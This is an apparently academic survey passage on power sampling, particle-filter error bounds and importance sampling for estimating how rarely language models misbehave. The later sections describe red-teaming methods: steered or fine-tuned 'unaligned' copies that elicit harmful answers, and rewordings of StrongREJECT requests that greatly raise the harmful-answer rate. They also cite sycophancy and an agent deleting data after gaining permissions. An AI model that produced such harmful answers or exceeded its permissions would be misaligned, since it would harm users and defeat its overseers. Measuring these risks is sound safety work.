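The measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the order-α entropy scored 0.806, but the log-probability of the returned answer alone scored 0.805. A related measure, which combines the order-1/2 entropy of the next-token probabilities across particles at each step and then adds up the steps, scored 0.850. It was the best signal requiring essentially no extra computation in 10 of 13 settings,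 but it doesn't estimate the Z of the power distribution, and part of its advantage remains when it uses only the returned answer.

The signal still has practical uses. Declining to answer the 20% most uncertain problems raised accuracy on the rest from 75.8% to 86.0%. The order-α estimate can also identify which problems are worth more particles. Running every problem with 8 particles, then rerunning the uncertain ones with 64, matched the accuracy of using 64 on every problem, with 34.2% fewer particles on average. That result used a different cutoff for each of three random seeds, while rerunning a fixed 60% of problems reduced particle use by 27.5%.

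### Do the samplers reach their target?

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that existing samplers don't come close to the power distribution at practical compute budgets. In their Power-SMC test with 64 particles, the effective sample size (ESS) fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling, and the final particles had only six distinct prefixes among them. On one MATH500 question, raising α from 1.5 to 4 barely changed the probability of the sampled texts.

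Separate runs can find different solutions even when the particles within each run are nearly identical. Azizi and colleagues found, for example, that 16 independent Power-SMC answers included a correct one for about 98% of MATH500 problems. The weak effect of α is harder to reconcile with accurate sampling.

Talwar and colleagues also tried a simple search that periodically keeps the most probable partial texts and copies them. This search reproduced most of the particle sampler's gains. Azizi and colleagues had found that best-of-64 did worse than Power-SMC, but their best-of-64 drew whole texts at temperature 1, whereas Talwar and colleagues' search samples at low temperature and selects during generation.

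To test the target itself, Talwar and colleagues trained a model to imitate the power distribution, using the base model's log-probability as the reward. Changing α affected this model as expected, but its accuracy gains over low-temperature sampling were noisy and limited to some models and tasks. We can't tell from the training loss how much error remains, because the loss differs from the KL divergence to the target by the unknown log Z. Still, if accurate sampling caused the earlier gains, a closer approximation should have produced them more reliably.

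### When is a more probable answer correct?

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) shows that as α increases, accuracy on a question changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log p0(s) under the current power distribution. Sharpening therefore raises accuracy only while correct answers to that question are, on average, more probable than wrong ones.

They compared probability with correctness for eight sampling methods on six benchmarks:

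- Across different questions, the answers with higher probability were usually correct more often, and the link was strongest on MATH500. The main exception was base models on a test of following instructions, where the correlation was negative.
- Across 32 answers to the same question, the correlation averaged about zero. Only MATH500 had a positive average. The correlation tended to be higher on questions that the model usually got right.
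- Changing a method's settings almost always changed the probability of its answers, but accuracy was about as likely to move in the opposite direction as in the same one.
- No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling on all the benchmarks, even with its best setting chosen afterwards.

The correlation across questions can reflect difficulty, since models tend to write short, confident answers to easy questions. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that answer length alone predicts correctness on MATH500 with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.85. The correlation across questions is useful for deciding which answers to trust, but power sampling has to choose between answers to the same question, where the correlation is weak.

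Those 32 answers came from low-temperature sampling, which had probably already removed many of the worst texts. The correlation might be stronger among ordinary samples. This would explain why low temperature helps so much and further sharpening adds less.

Sharpening can also harm methods that combine several answers. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) compares majority votes over eight samples from the base model with majority votes over eight samples from power sampling with α = 4. Power sampling lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. In a representative setting, the total probability of correct solutions rose, but the probability of the strongest wrong answer rose more. This can happen when many moderately probable solutions share the correct answer, as in the second version of the A and B example.

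The same α also has very different effects on different questions. With α = 4, a gap of 1 between two texts' log-probabilities multiplies their relative weight by about 20, while a gap of 10 multiplies it by about 10 trillion. Yang and colleagues therefore propose weighting texts by their probability rank within each question and limiting the bonus for the highest-ranked ones.

These results are compatible with the gains from voting that Ahmadi and colleagues report, because those gains are relative to drawing a single power sample, while the drop here is relative to voting over ordinary samples.

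### What this says about a model's abilities

On these benchmarks, small open models give correct solutions enough probability for a sampler to find many of them without training or an external scorer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, Karan and Du found that the base model catches up with power sampling when both get enough attempts, which suggests that the sampler mainly makes it easier to reach solutions the base model can already produce. This evidence supports a narrower claim than either paper makes. Karan and Du conclude that base models are much better at reasoning than ordinary sampling suggests, and *Scalable Power Sampling* describes the abilities credited to reinforcement learning as largely latent in the base model.

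The evidence doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning adds something new. The comparison covers one training method, applied to a small set of mathematics problems, and the trained Qwen models still do better on MATH500. Some of the "base" models had also been trained further before these experiments. Phi-3.5-mini had been trained to follow instructions, and Qwen3-4B had been trained to reason.

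If power sampling doesn't find an ability, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because the method suppresses solutions that the model rarely writes. It is also weak evidence that the model lacks a rare misbehaviour, which usually becomes rarer when α is above 1. Samples from the power distribution are also a poor guide to how often users would see a behaviour, unless one reweights them to match the base model's distribution.

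## How many particles are needed, and how to check the samples

A particle sampler's output approaches its target as the number of particles, N, grows, but a user with 32 particles also needs to know how far off the samples may be. Golowich and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error for any N. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same set of texts. If a user picks one text from a run, an error of 0.1 means that the probability of getting any particular kind of text differs from the target probability by at most 10 percentage points.

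### The error bound

The bound covers a sampler that draws from the base model, weights each particle by the ratio of its new score to its old one, and resamples at every step:

error ≤ √(H² · C_act · (C_χ² + 1) / N).

N is the number of particles, and the other three quantities describe the problem:

- H is the number of steps, which may be tokens or longer blocks.
- C_act describes how far a single step must depart from the base model. It is the largest factor by which the target's probability for a next step exceeds the base model's. For a yes/no event, this is the most that one step can multiply the chance of success. In the AAA example, each A makes success ten times as likely, so C_act is 10.
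- C_χ² describes how wrong the scores on partial texts are. It is the largest chi-square divergence, over all steps, between the intermediate target that perfect scores would give and the one that the actual scores give.

At one step, this divergence is the average ratio of the score to the true expected potential, multiplied by the average of the inverse ratio, minus 1. Both averages are over the partial texts that the target would produce. The divergence is 0 if all the scores are too high by the same factor, and about 1 if half the texts have the right score and the other half have scores 5.8 times too low.

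Suppose H is 100, C_act is 5, C_χ² is 1, and the user wants an error of at most 0.1. The bound then requires 100² × 5 × 2 / 0.1², or ten million particles. That figure is useless for deciding how many particles to run, but the formula does show that the guarantee requires four times as many particles when the number of steps doubles or the allowed error is halved.

The true requirement can be far smaller. For the AAA example, the bound requires 9,000 particles for an error of 0.1, while the exact formula for the chance of success gives 32. (The theorem assumes positive scores, so failed texts should get a tiny score instead of zero, which barely changes the example.)

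If the sampler treats the whole text as one step, H is 1 and C_act is 1/p for an event of probability p. The bound then requires 100/p texts for an error of 0.1. With the numbers above, the guarantee for step-by-step sampling is better only when the event is rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Why the bound holds

The proof uses the forecast from the argument that Ẑ is unbiased, which starts at Z and ends at Ẑ.

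1. Pick one text from a finished run in proportion to its weight. Averaged over runs, Ẑ times the chance of picking a text s equals p0(s)φ(s) exactly. If Ẑ equalled Z in every run, the picks would therefore follow the target exactly. In general, the error is at most the average distance between Ẑ and Z, divided by 2Z.
2. That distance is at most the sum of the forecast's moves over the H steps.
3. Each move comes from averaging N independent draws, so its typical size shrinks as 1/√N. Relative to Z, it is at most √(C_act(C_χ² + 1)/N) on average.

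Adding up H moves gives the bound. The proof actually gives half the stated error, which would reduce ten million particles to 2.5 million.

Adding the sizes of the moves overestimates their combined effect, because random moves in opposite directions partly cancel. A proof based on variance could account for this cancellation, but Golowich and colleagues construct a case in which the variance of the running estimate of Z grows exponentially with the length of the text, even though C_act and C_χ² are both at most 2.

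A few texts can also make C_χ² very large. If the score is a million times too low for one in 10,000 of the target's partial texts, C_χ² is about 100, even though losing those texts would change the distribution by only 0.0001. A second version of the bound therefore treats texts whose scores are far too low as lost. It adds their probability under the target to the error at each step, and this added error doesn't shrink as N grows.

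### Particles that compete

Plain SMC is not exact even with perfect scores. Golowich and colleagues prove this with a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step. The potential doubles with each 1, so each token in the target distribution is 1 with probability 2/3.

With one particle, resampling does nothing, and 1 comes up half the time. With N particles, those that draw a 1 get twice the weight of those that draw a 0, but when many draw a 1 at the same step, the doubled weight helps each of them less because many of the others have it too. The probability of a 1 is therefore about 0.15/N below 2/3.

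This small bias adds up over a long text. In 10,000 tokens, the target has about 6,667 ones, with a standard deviation of 47. With 10 particles, the sampler produces about 148 too few ones, which is easy to detect. With 100 particles, the shortfall is about 15, well within the normal variation. The number of particles therefore has to grow in proportion to √H. For an error of 0.1, about 125 particles are enough here, while the general bound requires more than ten billion. The best possible dependence on H is still unknown.

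The remedy is SMC with rejection sampling. At each step, the algorithm does the following until it has N new particles:

1. Pick one of the current particles at random and extend it by one step from the base model.
2. Keep the result with probability (new score)/(η × old score), where η is at least the largest factor by which one step can raise the score.

In the example, η is 2, so the algorithm always keeps a 1 and keeps a 0 half the time. An accepted particle is then a 1 with probability exactly 2/3, even when there is only one particle, because each particle's chance of acceptance is independent of the others.

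The error bound for this method is the sum over steps of the square root of the chi-square divergence, divided by √N. With 100 steps and a divergence of 0.0001 at each, 100 particles guarantee an error of at most 0.1, whereas plain SMC needs five million when C_act is 5. If the scores are poor and the divergence at each step is 1, the method needs a million particles for the same guarantee and loses most of its advantage. Each particle takes about η attempts per step.

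Golowich and colleagues also apply rejection to whole runs. They accept a finished run with probability proportional to Ẑ and otherwise start again. This works because Ẑ times the chance of picking a given text, averaged over runs, is proportional to that text's target probability. If every score is within a constant factor of its true value, the required number of particles then grows only with the logarithm of 1/error.

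### The limit without look-ahead

All these samplers choose which particles to keep without using scores from later steps. Golowich and colleagues prove that any such method needs at least on the order of log H / log log H particles, even if C_act is 2 and every score is within a factor of about 20 of its true value.

In the simplest case of the proof, each token should match a hidden sequence somewhat more often than chance, but the scores reveal the correct value only after the token has been sampled. A single particle therefore matches the sequence no more often than chance.

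Several particles could try both values, so the proof uses a longer delay, in which the first token of a long block affects the scores only when the block ends. If all the particles choose the same first token, that choice is a guess. If they split up, each group has fewer particles for the rest of the block, which contains a smaller version of the same problem.

The limit is very weak in practice. With the theorem's constants, the formula gives 1.3 particles for a million-token text. The result shows only that the number of particles must eventually grow with length unless the sampler looks ahead, as one variant of Entropic Particle Filtering does with its trial steps.

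Golowich and colleagues compare SMC with an earlier alternative, a backtracking sampler that extends a single text and sometimes deletes its latest token. The two have similar guarantees, but the backtracking sampler takes on the order of H² sequential steps, while SMC takes H rounds and can extend all its particles in parallel.

### Errors that compound

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* instead assumes that every partial text's score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the average score of its one-step extensions under the base model. With perfect scores, the two would be equal. The discrepancy between them is called the Bellman error. The paper also assumes that a single step changes the score by a factor of at most L.

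Under these assumptions, plain SMC on a text of T steps reaches total variation error δ with

N = L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

particles. If ε is at most about 1/T, the power of 1 + ε stays below a constant, and the total work grows as L⁶T²/δ. For larger errors, the number grows exponentially with length. With T = 100, L = 5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 3 billion for ε = 0.01 and about 3 × 10³¹ for ε = 0.1.

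Small errors matter because they can compound. If they all go in the same direction, errors of 1% per step multiply to a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps, and errors of 10% multiply to a factor of almost 14,000.

The paper also proves that the exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for any algorithm that draws steps from the base model, looks up scores, and returns only text it has sampled step by step. Such an algorithm needs time on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) to get the error down to 1/3 on every problem with Bellman error ε. If only the limit L holds, it needs time on the order of L^(2T/3).

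This doesn't contradict the bound of Golowich and colleagues, which depends on the accumulated error, because a large Bellman error makes sampling hard only if the errors compound. If every score is within 10% of the truth, C_χ² is below 0.01 and hardly affects their bound. But a score that is 10% too high may have extensions whose scores are all 10% too low, so the Bellman error can reach 21%, and the formula above then requires more than 10⁵⁰ particles.

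One particle is enough if the proposal for each step is perfect. If the sampler chooses each step using scores with Bellman error ε, a single particle has an error of at most 2Tε, which more computation can't reduce. The paper removes this remaining error with Metropolis-Hastings, the accept-or-reject method that Karan and Du used for power sampling. The computation required then grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, though there is a small chance that the guarantee fails.

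### Testing the theory

Golowich and colleagues tested their bound on prompt switching because its target can also be sampled directly. The base distribution is a model's output under one prompt, and the target is the same model's output under another. The potential is the ratio of the text's probabilities under the two prompts. The same ratio for a partial text is the perfect score, so they could add controlled errors to it.

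The experiments used Qwen3-0.6B with 32 particles. In the first experiment, both prompts asked for the same story, so the base model already sampled from the target and any error came from misleading scores. The researchers made 50 sets of scores. Each set favoured a different style early on, such as a news article, and became correct by the last of 64 tokens. Less accurate scores led to larger sampling errors, with a correlation of 0.81.

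The second experiment used perfect scores and varied the target prompt. Sampling error increased with the average divergence per token between the target and the base model. In a third experiment, with 2 to 128 particles, SMC had lower error than both best-of-N and a method that used the scores to guide each text separately.

These results support the choice of the two quantities, but they don't test the formula. The researchers replaced both quantities with versions based on KL divergence, because C_act was too large to calculate and estimates of C_χ² were too noisy. They measured error by comparing the average log-probabilities of the outputs under the two prompts, which can miss other differences. They note that the chi-square divergences in these experiments were much larger than N, so the bound gave no guarantee.

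### Accuracy on mathematics problems

Puri and colleagues reported averages over whole benchmarks, which could have hidden many problems on which SMC did worse than best-of-N. Golowich and colleagues compared the two methods on individual Math500 problems, running each method 100 times per problem with a small Qwen2.5 generator, the PRM that Puri and colleagues preferred, and N = 32. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of problems, and results on AIME were similar.

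The sampler resampled after blocks of up to 64 tokens on Math500. The researchers cut each block back to the last full stop, line break or similar mark, because the PRM's scores were often unreliable in the middle of a sentence or formula.

They then took ten problems and varied how sharply the PRM separated good partial solutions from bad ones. A larger chi-square divergence often went with higher accuracy, although according to the theory a smaller one should help.

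For example, suppose that halfway through generation, 20% of the base model's partial solutions are correct and use algebra, 5% are correct and use geometry, and 75% are wrong. The target contains only the correct ones.

| Scores | Algebra | Geometry | Wrong | Share correct after resampling | Chi-square divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Sharp | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 96% | 166 |

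The sharp scores remove almost all the wrong solutions, but they also remove geometry, which makes up a fifth of the target. They therefore suit someone who wants a correct answer, but not a red-teamer who wants to know what kinds of failure a model produces and in what proportions. Golowich and colleagues suspect that something like this explains their result, and suggest that a theory of accuracy should address only whether the sampler reaches some part of the target.

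The experiment covers only ten problems and changes only the sharpness of one PRM, so it doesn't show that better PRMs are useless. It also departs from the theorem, which assumes that the final score is the true potential. Here the true potential is whether the answer is correct, but the PRM scores the finished solutions too, so its ranking errors still affect the output.

### Two bounds on log Z

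Outside such controlled tests, nobody knows the true expected potential, so a user can't calculate C_act or C_χ². Zhao and colleagues offer a check that requires neither, which bounds log Z between two averages.

The lower bound is the average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs. It is below log Z by at least the KL divergence of the sampler's output from the target. This divergence is large when the sampler produces texts that are unlikely under the target.

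The upper bound on log Z requires an exact sample from the target. The user includes this text as one of the N particles, with its tokens fixed in advance. Each resampling must keep at least one copy of it, and the other particles continue as usual. The average of log Ẑ over such runs exceeds log Z by at least the KL divergence from the target to the sampler's output distribution, which is large when the sampler misses texts that the target contains.

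The gap between the two averages is therefore at least the sum of both divergences. If the averages are log 0.0009 and log 0.0011, the gap is about 0.2, so at least one divergence is no more than about 0.1. By Pinsker's inequality, the corresponding total variation error is at most about 0.22.

The planted text has to come from the target distribution, because an ordinary run can miss part of the target without any sign of this in its output. If the text came from the sampler's own output, it would come from a region the sampler already reaches, and the average could fall below log Z.

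In the AAA example with twenty particles, planting AAA guarantees at least one survivor at every step. The upper average is about log 0.0022, and the true value is log 0.001. The distance between them is 0.78, but the actual divergence in that direction is only 0.39. The check is therefore valid but can overstate the error, as Golowich and colleagues warn.

The lower average is minus infinity here, because about 32% of ordinary runs find no AAA and log 0 is minus infinity. With 100 particles, only about one run in 12,500 fails this way, so an average over 1,000 runs would probably be finite, even though the exact average is still minus infinity. For yes/no events, the user should therefore report the share of failed runs separately.

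Zhao and colleagues used the two bounds on their toxic-story task. When they weighted whole texts from the base model, the lower bound was poor because the samples usually contained no qualifying story. With learned twist functions and enough particles, SMC brought the two bounds close together.

An accurate value of log Z also lets researchers check fine-tuned models. On a version of the task with a graded potential, Zhao and colleagues tested a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The divergence of its output from the target was 0.98, but the divergence of the target from its output was 1.32, which suggests that the model missed some kinds of toxic story. For a model trained with a method that penalises such gaps, the two divergences were 1.09 and 1.12 respectively.

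The main difficulty is getting the exact sample. Rejection sampling provides one, but the check then takes the most compute for the rarest events. Infilling is easier because the user can generate a complete text with the base model and treat its ending as the given condition. The rest of the text is then an exact sample for that condition. This works only for endings that the model happens to write, so the user can't use it to check samples for an ending they choose.

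### What a high effective sample size can hide

Computing the ESS doesn't require an exact sample, but the ESS can stay high even when the sampler has missed most of the target. Suppose half the base model's texts open with A and half with B. The potential is 1 for texts that open with A and 4 for texts that open with B, so Z is 2.5 and 80% of the samples should open with B. The scores wrongly assign 0.0001 to texts that open with B and 1 to texts that open with A.

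With 100 particles, about 99% of runs lose every B text at the first resampling and so miss 80% of the target. All the remaining weights are then equal, so the final ESS is 100 out of 100. Ẑ is about 0.5 in each of these runs, so repeating the sampler ten times would probably give ten similar and wrong answers.

In the other 1% of runs, one B text survives with a weight of 40,000 and Ẑ is about 200, so the average of Ẑ over all runs is still 2.5.

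An exact target sample would probably reveal the problem, because it opens with B 80% of the time. Planting a B text gives Ẑ of about 200, compared with 0.5 in ordinary runs. But if the missing region made up only 1% of the target, you would need about 300 exact samples for a 95% chance of getting at least one text from that region.

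## Reweighting whole sequences from an altered model

Particle samplers depend on scores for unfinished texts, but a user can estimate how often a model misbehaves without such scores. The user alters a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, then samples complete texts from it. This is simple importance sampling with the copy as the proposal q. Each text s that shows the misbehaviour gets the weight p0(s)/q(s), where p0 is the base model's distribution, and every other text gets 0. The average weight estimates Z, the probability that the base model misbehaves.

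The base model stays fixed. The altered copy only supplies texts, and the base model assigns each one a probability. Even if half of the copy's answers are harmful, the base model's estimated rate of harmful answers may be one in a million. A single harmful answer from the copy is weak evidence about the base model, because language models give some probability to almost every text, including texts they might never produce in practice.

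### How the weights grow unstable

Both models write one token at a time, so the weight is a product with one factor per token:

w(s) = [p0(x1) / q(x1)] · [p0(x2 | x1) / q(x2 | x1)] · … · [p0(xT | x1, …, xT−1) / q(xT | x1, …, xT−1)].

Small differences between the models compound over the length of a text, even when they are unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose the base model chooses between two equally likely tokens at every position, and the copy chooses them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The effective sample size of n texts, each T tokens long, is then about n × 0.99^T. For a thousand texts, this is about 366 at 100 tokens but only about 7 at 500 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the text with the largest weight typically has about a quarter of the total weight.

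Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts. Relative to Z², the variance with n texts is

(1 − r)/(r·n) + D/(r·n),

where r is the share of the copy's texts that show the behaviour. D is the chi-square divergence between the target and the copy's own qualifying texts. It is 0 if the copy writes the different forms of the behaviour in the same proportions as the base model.

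If r is 0.5 and D is 0, 100 texts give a relative error of 10%. If D is 9, the same accuracy takes 1,900 texts. For an event with probability 10^-6, sampling from the base model would take 100 million texts to reach that accuracy, so even a mediocre copy can greatly reduce the number needed. Altering the copy more strongly usually raises both r and D, so the best copy is rarely the one with the highest r.

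### When the copy misses part of the behaviour

A large D is hard to notice. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer to some request with probability 10^-5. It warns the user first in 90% of these harmful answers and complies at once in the other 10%. The copy complies at once in half of all its answers, but gives a harmful answer with a warning in only 1 of 10,000.

If each run draws 500 texts from the copy, about 95% of runs contain no harmful answer with a warning. These runs have about 250 hits, each with a weight of 2 × 10^-6, and give an estimate of about 10^-6, ten times too low. The weights are equal and repeated runs agree, so nothing looks wrong. In most of the remaining runs, one answer with a warning appears, with a weight of 0.09, and the estimate is about 18 times too high. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 810,000 texts.

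Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. It can occur even if the copy writes every form of the behaviour more often than the base model does. In the example, the copy writes harmful answers with warnings 11 times as often, but the other kind 500,000 times as often.

### Steered copies

Angell and colleagues used this method on the 313 harmful requests described earlier, which come from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Taking 10,000 samples per request instead of one greedy answer had raised the share of requests with a harmful answer from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 16.6% to 99.5% for the small Llama-3.2-1B. This took more than three million answers per model, so a way to estimate the risk from fewer answers would be useful.

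They make the altered copy by activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations while it writes. This makes harmful answers more likely without any training, and a single number sets the strength. Two further adjustments keep the copy close to the original:

- **Mixing.** At each token, the sampler averages the steered model's probabilities with the original model's. If the original gets a share of 10%, no token's factor in the weight can exceed 10. That rules out infinite weights, but it does little about length, because 100 such factors could still multiply to 10^100.
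- **Switching.** The steered model writes only the first part of the answer and the original model writes the rest. Every factor after the switch is 1, so the weight stops changing. In the two-word example, switching after 50 tokens would keep the effective sample size at about 60% of n, however long the text.

Switching should work best when the opening largely decides whether the answer is harmful. If the behaviour appears only late in a text, the original model will probably be producing its usual output by then.

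To choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point, Angell and colleagues first generate answers with many random combinations of the three. They then pick the combination that gives the highest probability to the harmful answers, counting each answer in proportion to its importance weight. This approximately minimises the KL divergence of the target from the copy. They search on 10% of the requests and use the chosen combination for all of them. The choice depends only on harmful answers generated during the search, so it may favour a copy that misses other kinds.

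### How far the steered estimates can be trusted

Most estimates made from 1,000 of the steered copy's answers per request agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 10^-4.

They also tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, with 20 leading but harmless questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

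The comparison provides little evidence about events much rarer than 10^-4, because 10,000 samples can't measure them. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. A request with a true rate of 10^-5 is therefore included only if a harmful answer appears by chance, and its reference value is then at least ten times too high.

Some of the paper's estimates are far below this range, such as 5 × 10^-12 for one request to Phi-4. Checking that estimate by ordinary sampling would take trillions of answers, and a copy that missed the main form of the behaviour could produce an equally low estimate.

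High estimates are easier to check. The researchers had another model reword each request in up to 25 ways and estimated the risk of every version. Rewording often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. They then took 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 requests, using both the original wording and the one with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, so the wordings with the highest estimates were in fact riskier.

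Estimates for many requests can also help predict the worst case among new ones. If a share F of requests have a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F^n. For example, if 1% of requests exceed τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests will. This worked well when Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests and tested it on the other 70%. However, they split the rewordings at random, so both groups probably contained versions of almost every request, and predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

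The experiments cover single answers from models that don't reason before answering. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include every reasoning token, even if the judge reads only the final answer. The reasoning may be thousands of tokens long, which would make the weights much less stable unless the copy switches back early.

### Training the copy

Steering requires examples of the behaviour, and choosing the settings requires sampled outputs that show it. When the behaviour's probability is around 10^-8, neither may be available. Yang and colleagues' Iterative Unalignment instead trains the copy by making small changes to its weights, and it needs no examples of the behaviour.

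It relies on a surrogate, a signal that can be computed for any text and tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that a particular word appears, the surrogate is the average log-probability that the copy assigns to that word at each position. The surrogate can therefore guide training even if the word never appears.

Each training step does the following:

1. Draw 128 texts from the current copy.
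2. Change the copy's weights to increase the surrogate minus λ times a penalty. The penalty is the KL divergence of the copy's next-token probabilities from the base model's, summed over the positions in the text.
3. Raise λ if the importance weights in the batch have become too uneven, and lower it if they are more even than necessary.

After 300 steps, training stops and the copy generates fresh texts for the estimate. The base model's weights never change.

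The KL penalty responds to what the copy writes too often, which shows up in the copy's own texts. The variance of the importance weights would be a more obvious penalty, but the texts that contribute most to it are those the copy writes too rarely, so they are usually absent from a batch of its output. The KL penalty can't recover a form of the event that the copy misses, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform weights in a batch don't prove that the copy covers the whole event.

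A surrogate that is too broad does less harm than one that is too narrow. Suppose the event is that an AI agent obtains extra permissions and then deletes important data. A surrogate that rewards any delete command would produce many texts in which the agent never obtains the permissions. Those texts get weight 0 and only waste computation. A surrogate for one way of deleting data could cause under-coverage. In a small test with a copy trained for one word, the error grew both when the event required additional words and when it allowed alternative ones.

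### Testing against known probabilities

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were a given token appearing in a short text, with probabilities down to about 10^-9.

They could measure such small probabilities because the model gives a probability for every possible next token. For each ordinary text, they added up the given token's probability at every position up to and including its first appearance. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability of the event, and even texts without the token contribute to the estimate. With about a million texts, the standard error was around 1% for the rarest events. The methods under test didn't use these sums for their final estimates, which counted only whether each text contained the token.

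To compare methods, they calculated how many powers of ten separate each estimate from the true value, and took the 95th percentile over repeated runs. An error of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true value. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. The more common measure, mean squared relative error, penalizes methods that miss the event too lightly, because an estimate of zero has a squared relative error of only 1, while an estimate ten times too high has a squared relative error of 81.

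The table shows what GPT-2 Small needed to reach an error of 1. The first two rows are averages over ten events, and the last column includes training.

| Event | Probability | Ordinary samples | Samples from the trained copy | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, texts of 10 tokens | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| One token, texts of 50 tokens | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
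| Three tokens in order, texts of 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, texts of 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10^-6 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three tokens in order, texts of 10 tokens | 2.6 × 10^-3 | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times slower) |

For texts of 50 tokens, the method took about 37 minutes per event on one GPU, while ordinary sampling would have taken about 25 days. In their abstract, Yang and colleagues claim an average gain of more than 800-fold for events rarer than 10^-7. That figure is for the single-token events on GPT-2 Small, where the gain stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy level they plotted.

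The method is not worthwhile for common events, because training takes the same amount of compute however few samples are needed afterwards. For the three-token events, it became worthwhile once the probability fell below a threshold between about 10^-4 and 10^-5. Liu and colleagues avoid this training with a method that samples only from the original model.

The three-token events are also more common than the single-token ones in the table, which by itself reduces the possible gain. But tokens in any order were harder than tokens in a fixed order, because the copy has to cover all six orders in suitable proportions.

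These tests favour the method in two ways. First, the token probabilities that give the true answer also provide an excellent surrogate, whereas a real failure such as deleting data has no surrogate so readily available. Second, the texts are very short. Gemma-2 was tested only on 10-token texts, where it needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 Small for single-token events of similar rarity. The results therefore don't show whether the weights would stay stable over an answer of several hundred tokens.

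### Revising complete texts

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, revise complete texts with the same kind of Markov chain that Karan and Du use, without an altered copy of the model. Their target is p0(s) multiplied by exp(λ·g(s)), where g is a score for the whole text and λ sets how strongly the chain favours high scores.

They run several chains with different values of λ and pool the texts. To recover the base model's distribution, each text gets a weight proportional to

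1 / Σ aₖ exp(λₖ g(s)) / Zₖ, summed over the chains,

where aₖ is chain k's share of the texts and Zₖ is its normalising constant. The base model's probabilities cancel, so the weight depends only on the score and is not a product over tokens. The method has to estimate the Zₖ from the same texts, however, and the chains must reach the event in the first place.

Dorman and colleagues tested this on the very small model TinyStories-8M, looking for stories that were unusually hard to read or had unusually high or low probability. In slides for a talk with the same title, Dorman (2026) reports a 10^8-fold improvement over direct sampling. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody has independent reference values for the rarest of these scores.

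They therefore ran the sampler on five of their single-token events, with 128,000 texts per event and somewhat more computing time than their own method used. The sampler estimated 6.0 × 10^-4 for an event with probability 6.2 × 10^-4, and 7.4 × 10^-6 for one with probability 1.1 × 10^-5. For the three rarer events, with probabilities from 1.8 × 10^-6 down to 1.4 × 10^-8, it found no examples and returned zero, even though the chains could pass the standard convergence check. Iterative Unalignment's estimates were within a factor of 1.6 for all five events.

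Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the Markov chain's small steps, which make isolated groups of qualifying texts hard to find. The choice of λ may also have contributed. They used values from 0.1 to 1 for every event, without tuning. The token appeared only 1.7 times as often as normal for the most common event and about 6 times as often for the next. With so little amplification, a sample of 128,000 texts would probably not include a one-in-a-million event. Larger values of λ might have worked better, as might a score that rewarded actual appearances of the token.

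## Particles against whole-sequence reweighting on rare behaviours

An altered copy of a model and a particle sampler can both find rare behaviour and estimate its probability. The toxic-story test by Zhao and colleagues is useful for comparing them because it used the same learned scores for whole-sequence reweighting and for particles. The task was to sample TinyStories-33M continuations of "Once upon a time, there was a" that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic.

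The scores came from twist functions, networks trained to estimate a partial text's expected final potential. Zhao and colleagues used them in two ways. One was to resample partial texts written by the base model. The other was to build them into the proposal, which then draws the next token with probability proportional to

p0(xₜ | sₜ₋₁) · ψₜ(sₜ).

They judged each sampler by how closely its upper and lower bounds on log Z agreed.

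| Tokens drawn from | Whole texts, no resampling | With resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Usually no hits | Accurate with enough particles |
| Base model combined with twists | Accurate with far fewer texts | About the same as without resampling |

With the twists in the proposal, the sampler needed orders of magnitude fewer texts, and resampling neither helped nor hurt.

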